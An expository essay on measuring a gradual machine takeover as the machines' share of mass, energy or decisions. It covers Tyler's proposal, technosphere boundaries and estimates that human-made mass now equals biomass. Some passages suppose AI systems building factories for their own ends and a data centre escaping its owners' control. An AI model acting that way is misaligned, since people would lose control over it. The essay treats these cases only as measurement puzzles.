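# Measuring how much of the world's resources machines hold

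## The idea of measuring a machine takeover by shares of resources

A machine takeover is a hypothetical change in which machines displace people, and perhaps other living things, from their dominant place on Earth. Popular accounts tend to picture it as a single event in which an AI system escapes control and seizes power. It could also happen gradually, through millions of separate decisions to automate a job, build a data centre or buy another car. A gradual takeover should still be detectable, because a growing share of the world's matter, energy, money and computing would probably go to machines as they displaced living things. People can estimate these quantities, some well and others only roughly.

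Tim Tyler's *Measuring the Machine Takeover*, the transcript of a video that Tyler posted to a blog in July 2009, is an early and plain statement of the idea. It proposes comparing the total weight of machines with the total weight of organisms. The essay gives no figures, but it is still useful for its reasons for measuring weight rather than intelligence and for the alternatives it lists.

### Tyler's reasons for weighing machines

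Tyler says machines resemble animals in that they have senses, actuators (parts that act on the world, such as motors), processors and memory, and they take in concentrated energy and give off heat. They cannot reproduce on their own, but he gives this little weight because they appear in huge numbers anyway. He says their rise has gone on for centuries, and that they have recently acquired close analogues of nervous systems.

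The forecast that follows assumes that machines improve much faster than people. Tyler cites an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines evolve about 10 million times faster than the DNA-based life that preceded them, while the human body and brain hardly change. If that continues, machines will probably become much more capable than people and displace them in the labour market, and he thinks it prudent to consider that the same may eventually happen throughout the biosphere. Bank tellers, checkout assistants and clerks were already losing work to machines in 2009. Many could move to better-paid jobs, but he expected that option to disappear. The argument depends less on Moravec's number than it seems to, since it requires only that machines keep improving faster than bodies do, which is hard to dispute. The step from the labour market to the biosphere is weaker, because a machine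 can take a clerk's job without taking the clerk's food or land.

Comparing machines with organisms makes sense only while one can tell them apart, so Tyler also has to address the prediction that the two will merge. He thinks this is unlikely. People work ever more closely with machines without building them into their bodies, and even those who dream of cyborgs usually imagine that the human parts would remain distinguishable. He does not expect genetic engineering to blur the line soon either, because he thinks ethical objections and disgust will hold back heritable changes for generations and gene therapy can do little in adults. A reader who doubts this forecast can still accept the measure for now, since a pacemaker weighs only a few tens of grams and even a generous count of implants would barely change a comparison by mass.

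Tyler rejects two ways of tracking machines' progress that were already familiar when he wrote. One was to give them intelligence tests, and the other was to have them play the imitation game, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in conversation. Engineers had deliberately built machines to be good at things people are bad at, such as mental arithmetic, so he thought it unfair to test them on human strengths. He also considered imitating people a minority use for machines, and a deceptive one, and hoped it would have few practical applications. That hope did not come true, since computers now hold humanlike conversations for a mass market. His point about fairness also weakens as machines take on more of the tasks that only people used to do.

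A better reason to leave tests aside is that test scores don't measure how much of the world's resources machines hold. One program on one computer could outscore every living person while using only a few kilograms of material and a few hundred watts of power. Most of the world's cars would fail any intelligence test, but together they take up an enormous amount of steel, fuel and land.

Tyler prefers "ecological" measures. He argues that machines and people compete for material and energy because they occupy the same ecosystem, and that society will decide what proportion of natural resources goes to each. He would measure that proportion. This argument doesn't fit well with what he has just said about complementary design, because complements do not simply compete. A tractor, for example, uses steel and diesel, which people can't eat, to help grow more food. And if society allocates the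 resources, people give machines their share rather than machines seizing it. The machine share can still be calculated, but both points affect how a large one should be interpreted.

The essay raises several options for what to compare. Tyler supposes that economists would compare the cost of constructing machines with the cost of constructing humans, which would show how much society is willing to spend on each. He himself advocates a simpler measure, the mass of the engineered parts of the biosphere compared with the mass of the evolved parts. He admits that this is crude, and that deciding what to weigh may be harder than weighing it, with concrete slabs and wooden bookshelves among the awkward cases. A narrower version therefore leaves out structure and counts only working parts (sensors, processors and actuators).

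The last option is to weigh the material that stores heritable information. In organisms this is mostly nucleic acids, such as DNA. Their mass would be compared with that of whatever physically carries memes, the units of culture that people copy from one another. This option fits the question least well of the four, because much of culture is stored in human brains and printed books, which aren't machines. It would therefore compare culture with genes rather than machines with organisms.

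In 2009, Tyler concluded that the takeover had not yet happened. He thought it clear that nature's sensors, processors, actuators and genes outweighed their engineered counterparts in every category.

### The machine share and the choices behind it

All four options have the same form. Take some quantity, find how much of it machines hold (M) and how much is held by whatever one compares them with (C), and divide:

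machine share = M / (M + C)

The result runs from 0, where machines hold nothing, to 1, or 100%, where they hold everything that the two sides have between them. Equal amounts give 50%. Near the top, a small rise in the share takes a large change in the ratio of M to C. Tyler asked viewers whether they would concede a takeover at 90% and at 99%. At 90%, machines hold nine units for every one on the other side, and at 99% they hold ninety-nine, so M must grow elevenfold relative to C to move between those levels. The denominator leaves out whatever belongs to neither side, such as bare rock or seawater, so machines with a 60% share may hold only a tiny part of all there is.

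Anyone who fills in the formula makes four choices, and it is easy to make some of them without noticing. There is the definition of a machine. The usual one here is a non-living made object that uses energy to do physical work or process information, which takes in a car, a refrigerator and a server but not a brick. There is the comparison group, which may be humans, all animals or all life; since plants make up most of the mass of living things, the widest group gives by far the lowest share by mass. There is the unit, whether kilograms, joules, dollars or calculations per second. And there is the relation, meaning what it takes for a machine to "hold" a resource at all. That word can mean at least four things:

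- Machines embody the matter that they consist of. The steel in a crane is in this sense the crane's.
- Machines consume the resources that people use up in running them, such as electricity and fuel, and on a wider reading the materials and labour that go into building them.
- Machines decide over a resource when their output settles where it goes and no person makes the choice in the particular case.
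- Machines own a resource when the law gives them title to it. At present it gives them none.

Machines can embody, consume, decide over and own different amounts of resources, even in ordinary cases. A family car embodies a tonne or two of material and consumes fuel, but its driver decides where it goes and its buyer owns it. If software replaces the driver, the car embodies and consumes about as much as before, but a machine now steers it. A program that trades stocks embodies almost no material and draws little power, yet it may decide how to invest millions of dollars that it doesn't own.

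Tyler's measures of resources "allocated to machines" cover what machines are made of and what they consume, but "takeover" usually refers to control. Much of the difficulty in the subject comes from weighing machines or metering their consumption and then drawing conclusions about who is in charge.

### A firm with 300 people and 2,500 computers

Tyler applied the idea in February 2011, in the comments on Phil Goetz's LessWrong post *The UFAI among us*. ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human ones.) Goetz argued that corporations are already artificial intelligences, with people as their components. One comment suggested comparing a company that is 90% human and 10% machine with one of the reverse proportions. A participant wrote that their own company had about 300 people and 2,500 computers, that the computers worked all night, and asked, "Are we 90%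 machine?" Tyler replied with a link to the 2009 essay. He wrote that there were various ways of measuring, and proposed weighing the people and the computers, in particular their sensor, motor and computing elements. By that measure, the company was not yet 90% machine.

Nobody in the thread supplied any weights, but round numbers are enough to test the answer. Suppose a person weighs 70 kg and gives off 100 W of heat, and an office computer weighs 10 kg and draws 100 W. Suppose also that a human brain weighs 1.4 kg and the processor in each computer weighs 50 g.

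| Measure | Computers | People | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2,500 | 300 | 89% |
| Mass | 25,000 kg | 21,000 kg | 54% |
| Power | 250 kW | 30 kW | 89% |
| Mass of processing parts | 125 kg | 420 kg | 23% |

The questioner's 90% comes from counting people and computers. Measuring by power gives the same figure only because a person and a computer are each assumed to use 100 W. Tyler's "no" depends on measuring only the working parts, because by whole mass the firm is slightly more machine than human. Including the motor elements would probably strengthen his answer, since people carry many kilograms of muscle and an office computer has little more than a fan and perhaps a disk drive.

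None of these figures is very robust. If the staff had 2 kg laptops instead of 10 kg desktops, the share by mass would fall from 54% to 19%, with no change in how the firm operates. The share by processing parts rises to 75% if the main circuit board is counted with everything on it, at say 500 g, because the computers then have 1,250 kg of processing parts to the people's 420 kg. Tyler concedes that the line between a processor and its storage is not clear, and the answer here depends on where someone draws a line of that kind. The result also depends on the comparison group. If the denominator included all life, one ten-tonne tree in the car park would lower the share by mass from 54% to 45%.

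Measuring by ownership gives a different answer, zero, because the computers own nothing. But the firm does own things, and one comment in the thread pointed out that corporations have legal personality. Anyone who accepted Goetz's thesis and counted the corporation itself as a machine would have to change the machine-held share of the firm's desks and bank balance from 0% to 100%. Another participant objected that a corporation that makes money for itself is indirectly making it for its human shareholders. Under the usual definition, a corporation is not a machine, because it is a legal arrangement rather than an object.

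### Stocks, flows and absolute amounts

The questioner remarked that the computers work all night, so the comparison also has to account for time. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as tonnes of machinery, the number of chips in service or dollars of wealth. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as tonnes built per year, dollars earned per year, or joules used per second, which is what a watt measures. The office's mass is a stock and its power use is a flow. A share of a flow also depends on which hours are counted. If the staff are counted only during an eight-hour working day, they give off 240 kilowatt-hours a day against the computers' 6,000, and the machine share by energy rises from 89% to 96%.

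Stock and flow can give different shares even for the same material, because machines wear out sooner than people. When an amount holds steady, the stock equals the yearly flow multiplied by the average lifetime. A firm that replaces its 2,500 computers every five years buys 500 a year, or 5,000 kg. Maintaining a population of 300 people who each live 70 years takes a little over four new people a year, or about 300 kg of adult body mass. So machines make up 94% of the new mass each year and 54% of the mass in existence. Both shares are valid, but comparing a stock of machines with a flow of people, or the reverse, is meaningless.

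A share also doesn't show the amounts used to calculate it. If the firm doubles its computers and keeps its staff, the machine share by mass rises from 54% to 70%. It rises to the same 70% if the firm keeps its computers and dismisses half its staff, or 150 people. The share is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of M to C. Evidence of displacement therefore has to include changes in C itself. By head count, at least, the human side has not been shrinking, as the world's population has grown by well over a billion since Tyler proposed measuring its mass.

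## What counts as a machine

Most of the world is harder to sort than the firm's computers and staff. Tyler found two cases awkward: concrete, which is little more than crushed and reset rock, and a wooden bookshelf, which is clearly engineered but made of cellulose and lignin that a tree produced. Farmland, livestock and rubbish are also hard to classify. These decisions matter because the world contains far more concrete and ploughed soil than machinery.

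Earth scientists have a similar problem with the word *technosphere*, which means roughly all the things people have made, worldwide. The science writer Wil Lepkowski was apparently the first to use it, in 1960, and later writers have stretched it to cover disturbed soils, social processes and even ideas. Technosphere figures were not meant to measure a machine takeover, but they are an obvious source for anyone trying to measure one, and using them means accepting their definition of what to include.

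### Three boundaries for the technosphere

Peter Haff, an emeritus professor of geology and engineering at Duke University, draws the widest boundary. His handbook entry *Technosphere* (2023) describes an interlinked network of the world's people and their artefacts. The network includes most of the world's humans, domestic animals and plants, farm soils, transistors, artworks, corporations, political parties, armies and nation states. In an interview with Erich Hörl, Haff adds the bottles of water on the table.

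The things on this list are grouped by their behaviour. Haff treats the technosphere as a dynamical system, meaning a collection of parts that consumes energy and that an observer can recognise by the parts' organised motion. A commuter, a train and the company that runs the trains all belong to it because they act in coordination, whether or not they are alive. Haff expects resistance to this. In *The Anthropocene Illusion*, he attributes the reluctance to group people with hammers and washing machines to a belief that humans have an elevated status in nature.

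That may be a fair way to study civilisation as a physical system, but it can't be used to measure a machine share, because the formula needs two sides that don't overlap. In the firm with 300 people and 2,500 computers, all 46 tonnes of staff and equipment would count as technosphere. If the owners dismissed everyone and kept the computers, the technosphere would still make up 100% of the firm.

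In *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere*, Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues (2017) start from co-author Haff's concept but try to weigh only its physical part. They count any technological material with a distinguishable human component, going by signs of deliberate design, manufacture and processing. The active part includes buildings, roads, tools and machines, as well as farmland, managed forests, crops, domestic animals and sea floor that trawlers scrape for fish. There is also a residue of things that people have finished with, such as landfill, rubble, soil washed off fields and carbon dioxide from industry. One of their examples is the Teufelsberg, a hill in Berlin made of up to 80 metres of mostly wartime rubble.

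They include farmland in the technosphere because people continually use it to produce food for cities, but they acknowledge that it could equally be called a heavily modified part of the biosphere, the world's living things. They let the two overlap, much as water belongs to both the oceans and the atmosphere. The overlap does no harm in a description of the planet, but calculating a share this way would count the same crops twice. Suppose an island holds 40 tonnes of non-living artefacts, 40 tonnes of wild plants and animals, and 20 tonnes of crops. The technosphere's share is 60% if the crops are counted there and 40% if they are counted in the biosphere. Someone who combines published figures for the technosphere and the biosphere that both include the crops gets a total of 120 tonnes instead of 100, and a technosphere share of 50%.

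Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Delineating the technosphere*, set a much tighter boundary. Their technosphere consists of matter, other than food, that people have extracted from the rest of the Earth system and transformed into new states "that can provide end uses to humans". An end use is a practical service such as shelter, transport or communication. They spell out four exclusions:

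- Living things stay in the biosphere, and the test of life is whether an organism consists of cells with active ribosomes, the structures in which cells build proteins. People were part of the biosphere in the ancient past, the argument goes, and there was no moment when they left it.
- Institutions, corporations and social norms are not physical matter. Insofar as they exist physically, they exist in human brains, which are alive.
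- Objects leave the technosphere once they are no longer fit for an intended use, although something that people are repairing stays in.
- Waste is outside as well. It mixes into soil, water and air over anything from hours to millennia, and nobody could say at what point it stopped being waste.

This definition also excludes modified ground, so cropland soil and mine rubble belong to the "regosphere", the loose non-living material on top of the Earth's crust. These exclusions bring the total to about 1 trillion tonnes, compared with about 30 trillion under Zalasiewicz and colleagues' boundary.

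The argument about institutions places a company in the biosphere because the company depends on neurons, so it works only as long as people run the company. If a trading firm consisted entirely of programs that made contracts with one another, its rules would exist in chips and cables, and the same reasoning would seem to place them in the technosphere. Goetz's claim that corporations are already artificial intelligences fits Haff's boundary much better than this boundary.

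### Nine hard cases

The table applies each boundary to the same nine things, and the last column uses the usual definition of a machine (non-living, made and energy-using). Galbraith and colleagues explicitly classify the chicken, the sheep and the pacemaker. Crops and domestic animals are named by both Haff and Zalasiewicz and colleagues. Most of the other entries are inferred from the definitions.

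| Case | Haff | Zalasiewicz and colleagues | Galbraith and colleagues | Machine in the usual sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete slab in a floor | In | In | In | No |
| Wooden bookshelf | In | In | In | No |
| Wheat field | In | In | Out | No |
| Broiler chicken | In | In | Out | No |
| Genetically modified sheep | In | In | Out | No |
| Pacemaker in a patient | In | In | In | Yes |
| Ruined factory | Unclear | In, as residue | Out | No |
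| Landfill | Unclear | In, as residue | Out | No |
| Robot built from living cells | In | In | Out | No |

Of the nine things, only the pacemaker is a machine in the usual sense. Eight are products of human effort, and the ninth, the landfill, holds the waste from it. A technosphere total therefore can't stand in for a total of machines under any of these boundaries, because even the narrowest includes every floor slab and bookshelf.

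Some of the one-word entries in the table simplify a more complicated answer. Galbraith and colleagues count a slab as part of the building it supports. The same slab in a builder's yard is a component waiting for a use, which they keep separate from the technosphere in use, and after demolition it is rubble. They split a wheat field among several categories. The growing wheat is biosphere and the soil is regosphere. They leave out the harvested grain because it is food, and they put fertiliser with fuel and medicines in a separate class of things that people consume in a single use. Only the fence, the irrigation pipes and the tractor are technosphere. The bookshelf is easy to classify because they ignore what an object is made of. They class a jacket the same way whether it is nylon, cotton or leather.

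Haff's test is organised motion, so the ruin and the landfill are doubtful cases. An abandoned factory doesn't take part in any such motion, and Haff's phrase "waste products" suggests things the technosphere leaves behind. A landfill where trucks still arrive would fit his test better than a sealed one.

During the review of Galbraith and colleagues' preprint, *Resolving the Technosphere* (2024), a referee raised the problem of ruins. The referee lived next to a dilapidated building that nobody maintained but that people used as a skate park and a place to take drugs, and would still have counted it as part of the technosphere. The referee added that the pyramids of Giza must have left the technosphere at some point before tourists brought them back in. Galbraith largely accepted both points. He replied that the building might count under a revised wording, because it could still provide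 a use, and that the pyramids had dropped out while they served no one. He also argued that doubtful buildings have very little mass compared with the billions of tonnes of matter that is clearly waste. This is probably right for the total mass, but it is less reassuring for machines, which are a small part of that total and include many that sit unused, such as old phones in drawers.

The usual definition needs a similar rule, because a parked car uses no energy but should still count as a machine. The rule should sensibly require that a machine be *able* to run without major repair. A lathe in the ruined factory would then be a machine if it started when someone restored the power, but scrap if it had rusted solid.

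### Artificial things and non-living things

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from confusing two contrasts. One is between the artificial and the natural, or in Tyler's terms between what people have engineered and what has evolved. The other is between the non-living and the living. A car is both artificial and non-living, and a wild sparrow is neither, so the choice of contrast doesn't affect how they are classified. But a broiler chicken is alive and also the product of a long breeding programme, so its classification depends on which contrast one uses. The same is true of the wheat and the modified sheep. Galbraith and colleagues chose the living test partly for this reason. They think the word "artificial" encourages a false division between a natural world and a human one.

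The distinction between artificial and natural also has no obvious cut-off. Breeders have reshaped wheat over thousands of years without editing a gene, while a laboratory can change a single gene in a sheep. It isn't clear which is more engineered, but the living test classifies both the same way.

The living test is usually the right one for measuring a machine takeover. If farmers replaced every forest with wheat and chicken sheds, wild species would lose almost everything to people and the organisms people eat. That world could be thoroughly artificial and still contain hardly any machines. Counting the chickens as machines would measure human influence instead, which is also useful to know but is a different quantity.

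The living test works least well for robots built from living cells. Researchers have already designed tiny moving clusters of frog cells on a computer and then assembled them. These clusters have a designer and a task, and might one day have an artificial control system too. Any definition of machines that excludes living things would still count them as life, so the machine share would fall if engineered organisms displaced natural ones on a large scale. Tyler thought the engineered future would probably look little like today's world of DNA and protein, just as computers look little like abacuses. If he is wrong, the share will miss a good part of what worried him. It would be safer to report engineered organisms separately than to count them as either machines or life.

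### Machines that serve no human purpose

Galbraith and colleagues' exclusions otherwise suit a machine share fairly well, because they keep people, livestock and soil out of the machines' share. But the definition ends in two different ways that are not equivalent. In the main text, matter in the technosphere must be able to provide end uses "to humans", while in the paper's table of the Earth's spheres the phrase is "intended by humans". The skate park in the ruin is a use to humans that nobody intended, and a nest box provides a use that people intended for birds.

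Neither wording covers a machine that serves no human purpose. A factory that AI systems designed for their own ends, for example, might build robots that mine ore for more factories. No human would get any use from it, and none would have intended any. It isn't alive, so it can't belong to the biosphere either. Of the six spheres in the table, the only plausible one left is the regosphere, which would put a running factory in the same category as mine rubble and discarded soda cans.

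A share based on this boundary could therefore fall during a takeover. Suppose that machines and the comparison group each start with 100 units of some resource, so each has a 50% share. Machines that serve no one then gain 300 units, and half of the original machines stop serving people. Machines now hold 400 of the 500 units, or 80%. But only 50 of their units still provide end uses to humans, so the technosphere's share has fallen to 50 out of 150, or 33%.

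The wording is broader than this example suggests, because it requires only that an object *can* provide a use. A data centre that had escaped its owners' control could still run their payroll if they got it back, so it would arguably remain in the technosphere. The motives behind a building don't matter either. The referee who raised the skate park also mentioned China's "ghost towns", where developers put up apartments as investments rather than as homes, but Galbraith and colleagues classify a block of apartments as residential whatever the investors intended. Machines that make other machines also count, in a category for creating and maintaining the technosphere. On a generous reading, then, the definition would exclude only machines that people could not use even if they tried, or whose chain of products never yields anything useful. Hardly any such machines exist today, but there could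 be a great many in an advanced takeover.

Galbraith and colleagues wanted to connect the technosphere with human activities and well-being, and they deliberately kept society separate from it to preserve the independence of human agency, which critics thought Haff's version had failed to do. But a takeover measure has to leave open whether people are still in charge, and this boundary assumes that they are. Haff avoids the assumption by describing the technosphere as largely beyond human control. He says its intrinsic purpose is its own survival, which requires neither consciousness nor intention. His definition would include the factory that serves no one, but his boundary fails because it also includes people.

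The definition should still exclude living things but drop the reference to human purposes, as the usual definition of a machine does. "Made" in that definition has to include made by other machines, or the same problem returns. One could then count machines that serve people separately from those that don't. Growth in the second group would be much better evidence of a takeover than growth in the total.

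That division may be hard to make in practice. Galbraith and colleagues sort objects by the purpose people apparently made them for, so a hunting knife goes under collecting food and a kitchen knife under preparing it. They tried their categories on ethnographers' lists of 20 kinds of object among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari and 36 among the Nuvugmiut of northern Alaska, and then on 389 classes of modern traded goods. Nearly everything fit a category, although goods that handle information were hard to place. They note that a general-purpose robot able to do most human tasks would not easily fit any existing category.

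Such a robot would still belong to the technosphere as long as people could use it, but it would be hard to sort into a category because its purpose is harder to identify. The shape of a combine harvester shows that it cuts grain, which somebody probably means to eat, whereas the shape of a general-purpose robot doesn't show what it is being used for. It might cook someone's dinner one week and build server racks for another machine the next, and its mass and power use could be the same in both.

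### If people and machines merge

No boundary between people and machines would help if the two fused. Tyler replies that their parts would stay distinguishable, partly because what we see today is mostly "fyborgs, not cyborgs". A fyborg, or functional cyborg, is someone who depends on technology that isn't built into their body. A Way with Words' dictionary entry *fyborg* illustrates the term with a 2004 quotation from the philosopher Mark Rowlands, who held that human thinking had already become inseparable from the culture and information around it.

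Some philosophers think that relying on technology already merges people with machines. Levy's *Cyborgs-R-Us* argues that people are already cyborgs in a clear sense, because their cognitive abilities come as much from the world they have altered as from their brains alone. The *Scientific American* article *Becoming Cyborg* attributes a similar view about smartphone users to some anthropologists. Even if they are right, mass and energy can still be divided between a phone and its owner, since the phone weighs about 200 grams and charges from a socket, while the owner weighs about 70 kilograms and gets energy from food. Thinking is harder to divide. If someone follows a phone's directions across a city without looking up, it is not obvious how much of the route the person chose. This kind of dependence hardly affects a measurement of machines' share of matter, but it could seriously affect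 a measurement of their share of decisions.

Physical implants are fairly easy to count because they are distinct objects. A surgeon could remove and weigh the chips that some people now carry under the skin to open doors or make payments. The same principle applies to much larger replacements, so someone with 60 kilograms of living tissue and 10 kilograms of powered artificial limbs is 14% machine by mass. An artificial hip is part of the technosphere as Galbraith and colleagues define it, but it isn't a machine in the usual sense because it has no power supply and processes nothing. Energy could be harder to divide between person and machine. If engineers learned to run a pacemaker on the sugar in its wearer's blood, the wearer's food would power both the body and the pacemaker.

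Engineered tissue is a better test of Tyler's reply. Suppose a laboratory grows a patch of skin from a patient's own cells on a scaffold that later dissolves. Once the graft heals, nobody can say exactly where it ends, so nobody can reliably weigh the engineered and evolved matter separately. The living test still works, because the cells in the graft and the skin around it are all alive and so all count on the human side. The case is less clear before the operation, because Galbraith and colleagues' test refers to organisms, and a sheet of skin in a dish is made of living cells but isn't an organism.

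A gene-edited person has no separate machine part that could be removed. Tyler's answer was a forecast that engineering humans makes little sense, because evolution cobbled them together and their design is "a total mess". If that forecast is wrong, someone still has to decide how to count gene-edited people. If a doctor edits 1,000 base pairs of DNA (the paired chemical letters of the genetic code) in an embryo, the resulting adult might carry the change on both copies of a chromosome in 5 trillion cells. At about 650 atomic mass units per pair, the edited DNA in the whole body would weigh roughly 10 millionths of a gram. Anyone comparing engineered matter with evolved matter could count only that edited DNA, or could treat the whole person as an engineered object and count all 70 kilograms. The two answers differ by a factor of more than six billion, and the distinction between engineered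 and evolved matter doesn't settle which to use. Under the living test, no part of such a person counts as a machine.

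## The mass of everything people have made, against the mass of life

Tyler's simplest proposal was to weigh the engineered parts of the world against the evolved parts. Eleven years later, *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, did almost exactly that. It compared the mass of all the solid, non-living objects that people have made and still use with the mass of all living things. Each came to about 1.1 trillion tonnes.

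Their boundary is close to the one Galbraith and colleagues later drew for the technosphere. It counts crops and livestock as life and excludes rubble and ploughed soil. If everything on the human-made side counted as a machine, the machine share would be 50%. That definition is far wider than the usual one, since it includes even bricks. The shares below use it until the discussion returns to machines in the usual sense.

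### How to weigh the world's buildings and trees

The estimate of human-made mass comes from records of what people have extracted, produced and traded. Researchers take the stock at the end of one year, add the material built into lasting objects during the next, and subtract whatever went out of service. Production and trade statistics supply the additions, though the data on sand and gravel are poor. The subtractions are harder to measure. Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products*, explain that researchers using this method assume a lifetime for each kind of product and calculate the losses from that.

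Because construction has grown fast, the assumed lifetimes affect the calculated stock less than one might expect. If construction has grown by 3.5% a year, for example, raising the assumed lifetime of every building from 50 to 100 years increases the calculated stock by only about 17%, because most buildings are too new to have reached either age.

Elhacham and colleagues took a yearly series for 1900 to 2015 from the Institute of Social Ecology in Vienna. They extended it by assuming the stock kept growing at the rate of the series' last five years, so the 2020 total is partly a projection. Their starting value for 1900, 35 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt), comes from material flows since 1820. They counted everything made before 1820 as zero, which leaves out the pyramids and medieval cathedrals but barely changes the modern total.

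Plants make up about 90% of the mass of life. Elhacham and colleagues started from the average of seven global maps, about 450 Gt of carbon in living plants in 2010. They estimated changes between 1990 and 2017 by combining forest inventories and satellite data with 15 computer models of vegetation, but for earlier years they had only the models. They held the mass of everything other than plants constant for lack of better information. Adding this remaining tenth gives about 500 Gt of carbon. Each gram of carbon corresponds to about 2.25 grams of dry matter, so the total dry mass of life is a little over 1,100 Gt.

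The estimate of biomass is less certain than that of human-made mass, with a standard error of 16% against 6%. Sixteen per cent of 1,100 Gt is 176 Gt, and human-made mass grows by about 30 Gt a year, so an error of that size shifts the date when the two masses are equal by about six years. Elhacham and colleagues got a similar result, 2020 plus or minus six years, by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their error ranges. A 16% error in biomass would put the human-made share of the combined mass anywhere from 46% to 54%.

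### From 3% to half

At the start of the twentieth century, human-made mass was equal to 3% of dry biomass. The table shows how human-made mass grew, in gigatonnes, using Elhacham and colleagues' breakdown as reproduced by Visual Capitalist.

| Material | 1900 | 1940 | 1980 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 2 | 10 | 86 | 549 |
| Loose sand and gravel (aggregates) | 17 | 30 | 135 | 386 |
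| Bricks | 11 | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| Asphalt | 0 | 1 | 22 | 65 |
| Metals | 1 | 3 | 13 | 39 |
| Wood, paper, glass and plastic | 4 | 6 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | 35 | 66 | 295 | 1,154 |

Concrete and aggregates make up 81% of the 2020 total. The aggregates are mostly the bedding under roads and buildings, because gravel inside concrete or asphalt is counted as concrete or asphalt.

Elhacham and colleagues describe the total as doubling roughly every 20 years. This fits the figures well from 1940 onwards, but the first doubling took about 40 years. Growth peaked at more than 5% a year after the Second World War. The recent rate of 30 Gt a year is about 74 kg a week per person, which is more than most people weigh.

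Biomass hardly changed over the same 120 years. The human-made share rose from 3% to 50% almost entirely because the mass of human-made things grew 33-fold, so the rise since 1900 doesn't show them displacing life, at least by mass. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that people have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants since farming began, from about 2 trillion tonnes to 1 trillion. Most of that loss must have happened before 1900, because total biomass was already near its present level by then. People caused it mainly by clearing forests. If the lost plants were still standing, human-made things would make up about 34% of the combined mass today.

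The choice of comparison group affects the share more. All the world's animals have a dry mass of only about 4 Gt. If human-made mass is compared with animals alone, its share is 99.7%, which is above the higher of the two thresholds Tyler asked his viewers about.

### What reclassification does to the answer

In their supplement, Elhacham and colleagues recalculated the crossover date under other definitions. Their results are the best-measured example of how far classification can change an answer of this kind. The table below gives these dates and two from the main paper. The shares for 2020 are rough conversions. Where the mass that a definition adds or removes is not available, they are based on the assumption that human-made mass doubles every 20 years.

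| Change to the definition | Crossover year | Human-made share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None (objects in use, dry biomass) | 2020 | 50% |
| Move people to the human-made side | 2020 | 50% |
| Move livestock to the human-made side | 2020 | 50% |
| Leave out timber and paper | 2020 | 50% |
| Move crops and farm trees to the human-made side | 2014 | 54% |
| Add demolished and discarded objects | 2013 | 56% |
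| Add the extra carbon dioxide in the air | 1996 | 66% |
| Add earthworks, dredging and mining spoil | 1975 | about 80% |
| Weigh living things with their water | 2037 | 33% |

Counting people with their machines rather than with the animals has no visible effect on the total, because people are about 0.01% of biomass. The same is true of cattle and chickens. Tyler's wooden bookshelf can also go on either side, because all the timber and paper in use in 2014 came to less than 2% of human-made mass, which is less than the mass people add in a year. His other awkward case, the concrete slab, matters a great deal. Excluding concrete lowers the human-made share from about 50% to 35%, and excluding aggregates as well lowers it to 17%.

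Counting crops and farm trees as human-made shifts the date by six years, partly because it adds their mass to one total and subtracts it from the other. A six-year shift implies a transfer of roughly 90 Gt. Since the world's crops weigh only about 10 Gt, trees on farmland must account for most of the effect. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether farm trees, such as olive groves and rows of shade trees, are products of human effort.

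The extra carbon dioxide came to nearly a trillion tonnes by 2015, according to Zalasiewicz and colleagues. It is odd to count it as something people made, because nearly three quarters of its mass is oxygen, most of which was already in the air before it combined with carbon from fuel. Much of the human activity that produces it is running machines, so it may be more relevant to a machine takeover than gravel is, but it is exhaust and no machine holds it.

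The 1975 date depends on counting the earth, sediment and rock that people have moved, which is the largest and most loosely estimated addition to the total. To estimate earthworks, Elhacham and colleagues followed an earlier method and assumed that builders move two tonnes of earth for every tonne of cement and aggregate they use. They added dredged sediment and waste rock from mines, all accumulated since 1900. Objects in use weighed less than 300 Gt in 1975, so this material must already have weighed at least 800 Gt for the total to match the mass of life.

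Colin Waters, a geologist at the University of Leicester, dates the crossover to 1977 using a similarly wide definition. In Scientific American's *Human-Made Stuff Now Outweighs All Life on Earth*, he calls the default definition conservative because it counts a gold ring as only a few grams, although miners had to process a great deal of ore to make it. The article's figure of 4 million to 20 million tonnes of ore must be a mistake, because ore commonly holds around a gram of gold per tonne, so a ring would need only several tonnes. Even that is about a million times the ring's mass. The ore would count in the measure of consumption but not in the measure of what objects embody.

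### Dry or wet

Weighing living things wet instead of dry delays the date when human-made mass equals living mass. Only two other changes move that date further, and this one doesn't alter what counts as living or human-made. Fresh plant matter is about half water, so living things weigh about 2.2 trillion tonnes wet. By wet weight, human-made mass was only a third of the combined total in 2020. Elhacham and colleagues expect it to equal living mass around 2037, or around 2031 if demolished and discarded objects are included.

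Most people would probably take "the weight of all living things" to mean their wet weight. The water in a tree or a person is part of how the organism works. Using dry weight instead would raise the computers' share of the combined mass from 54% to 80% at the firm with 300 people and 2,500 computers. People are about 70% water, so each 70 kg staff member would count as 21 kg.

The reasons for using dry mass are mainly practical. Water content varies between tissues and species, and scientists have measured it in few of them. The conversion for roots, for example, uses 30 measurements from four tree species. The estimate of wet biomass therefore has an error of 22%, compared with 16% for dry biomass. Dry mass is better for following a trend, but the claim that human-made things "outweigh all life" was not true in 2020 if the water in living things is counted.

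### Thirty trillion tonnes

Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimate that the physical technosphere has a mass of about 30 trillion tonnes, 27 times the total for objects in use. The formula gives a share of 96% when this estimate is compared with dry biomass.

This estimate comes from treating each kind of altered land as a slab and multiplying its area by a typical thickness and density, rather than adding up materials. Cities, for instance, cover 3.7 million square kilometres. With a thickness of 2 metres and a density of 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, they have a mass of 11.1 trillion tonnes.

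| Component | Assumed thickness | Mass (trillion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Urban areas | 200 cm | 11.1 |
| Rural housing | 100 cm | 6.3 |
| Pasture | 10 cm | 5.0 |
| Cropland | 15 cm | 3.8 |
| Trawled sea floor | 10 cm | 2.3 |
| Everything else | 10–100 cm | 1.7 |

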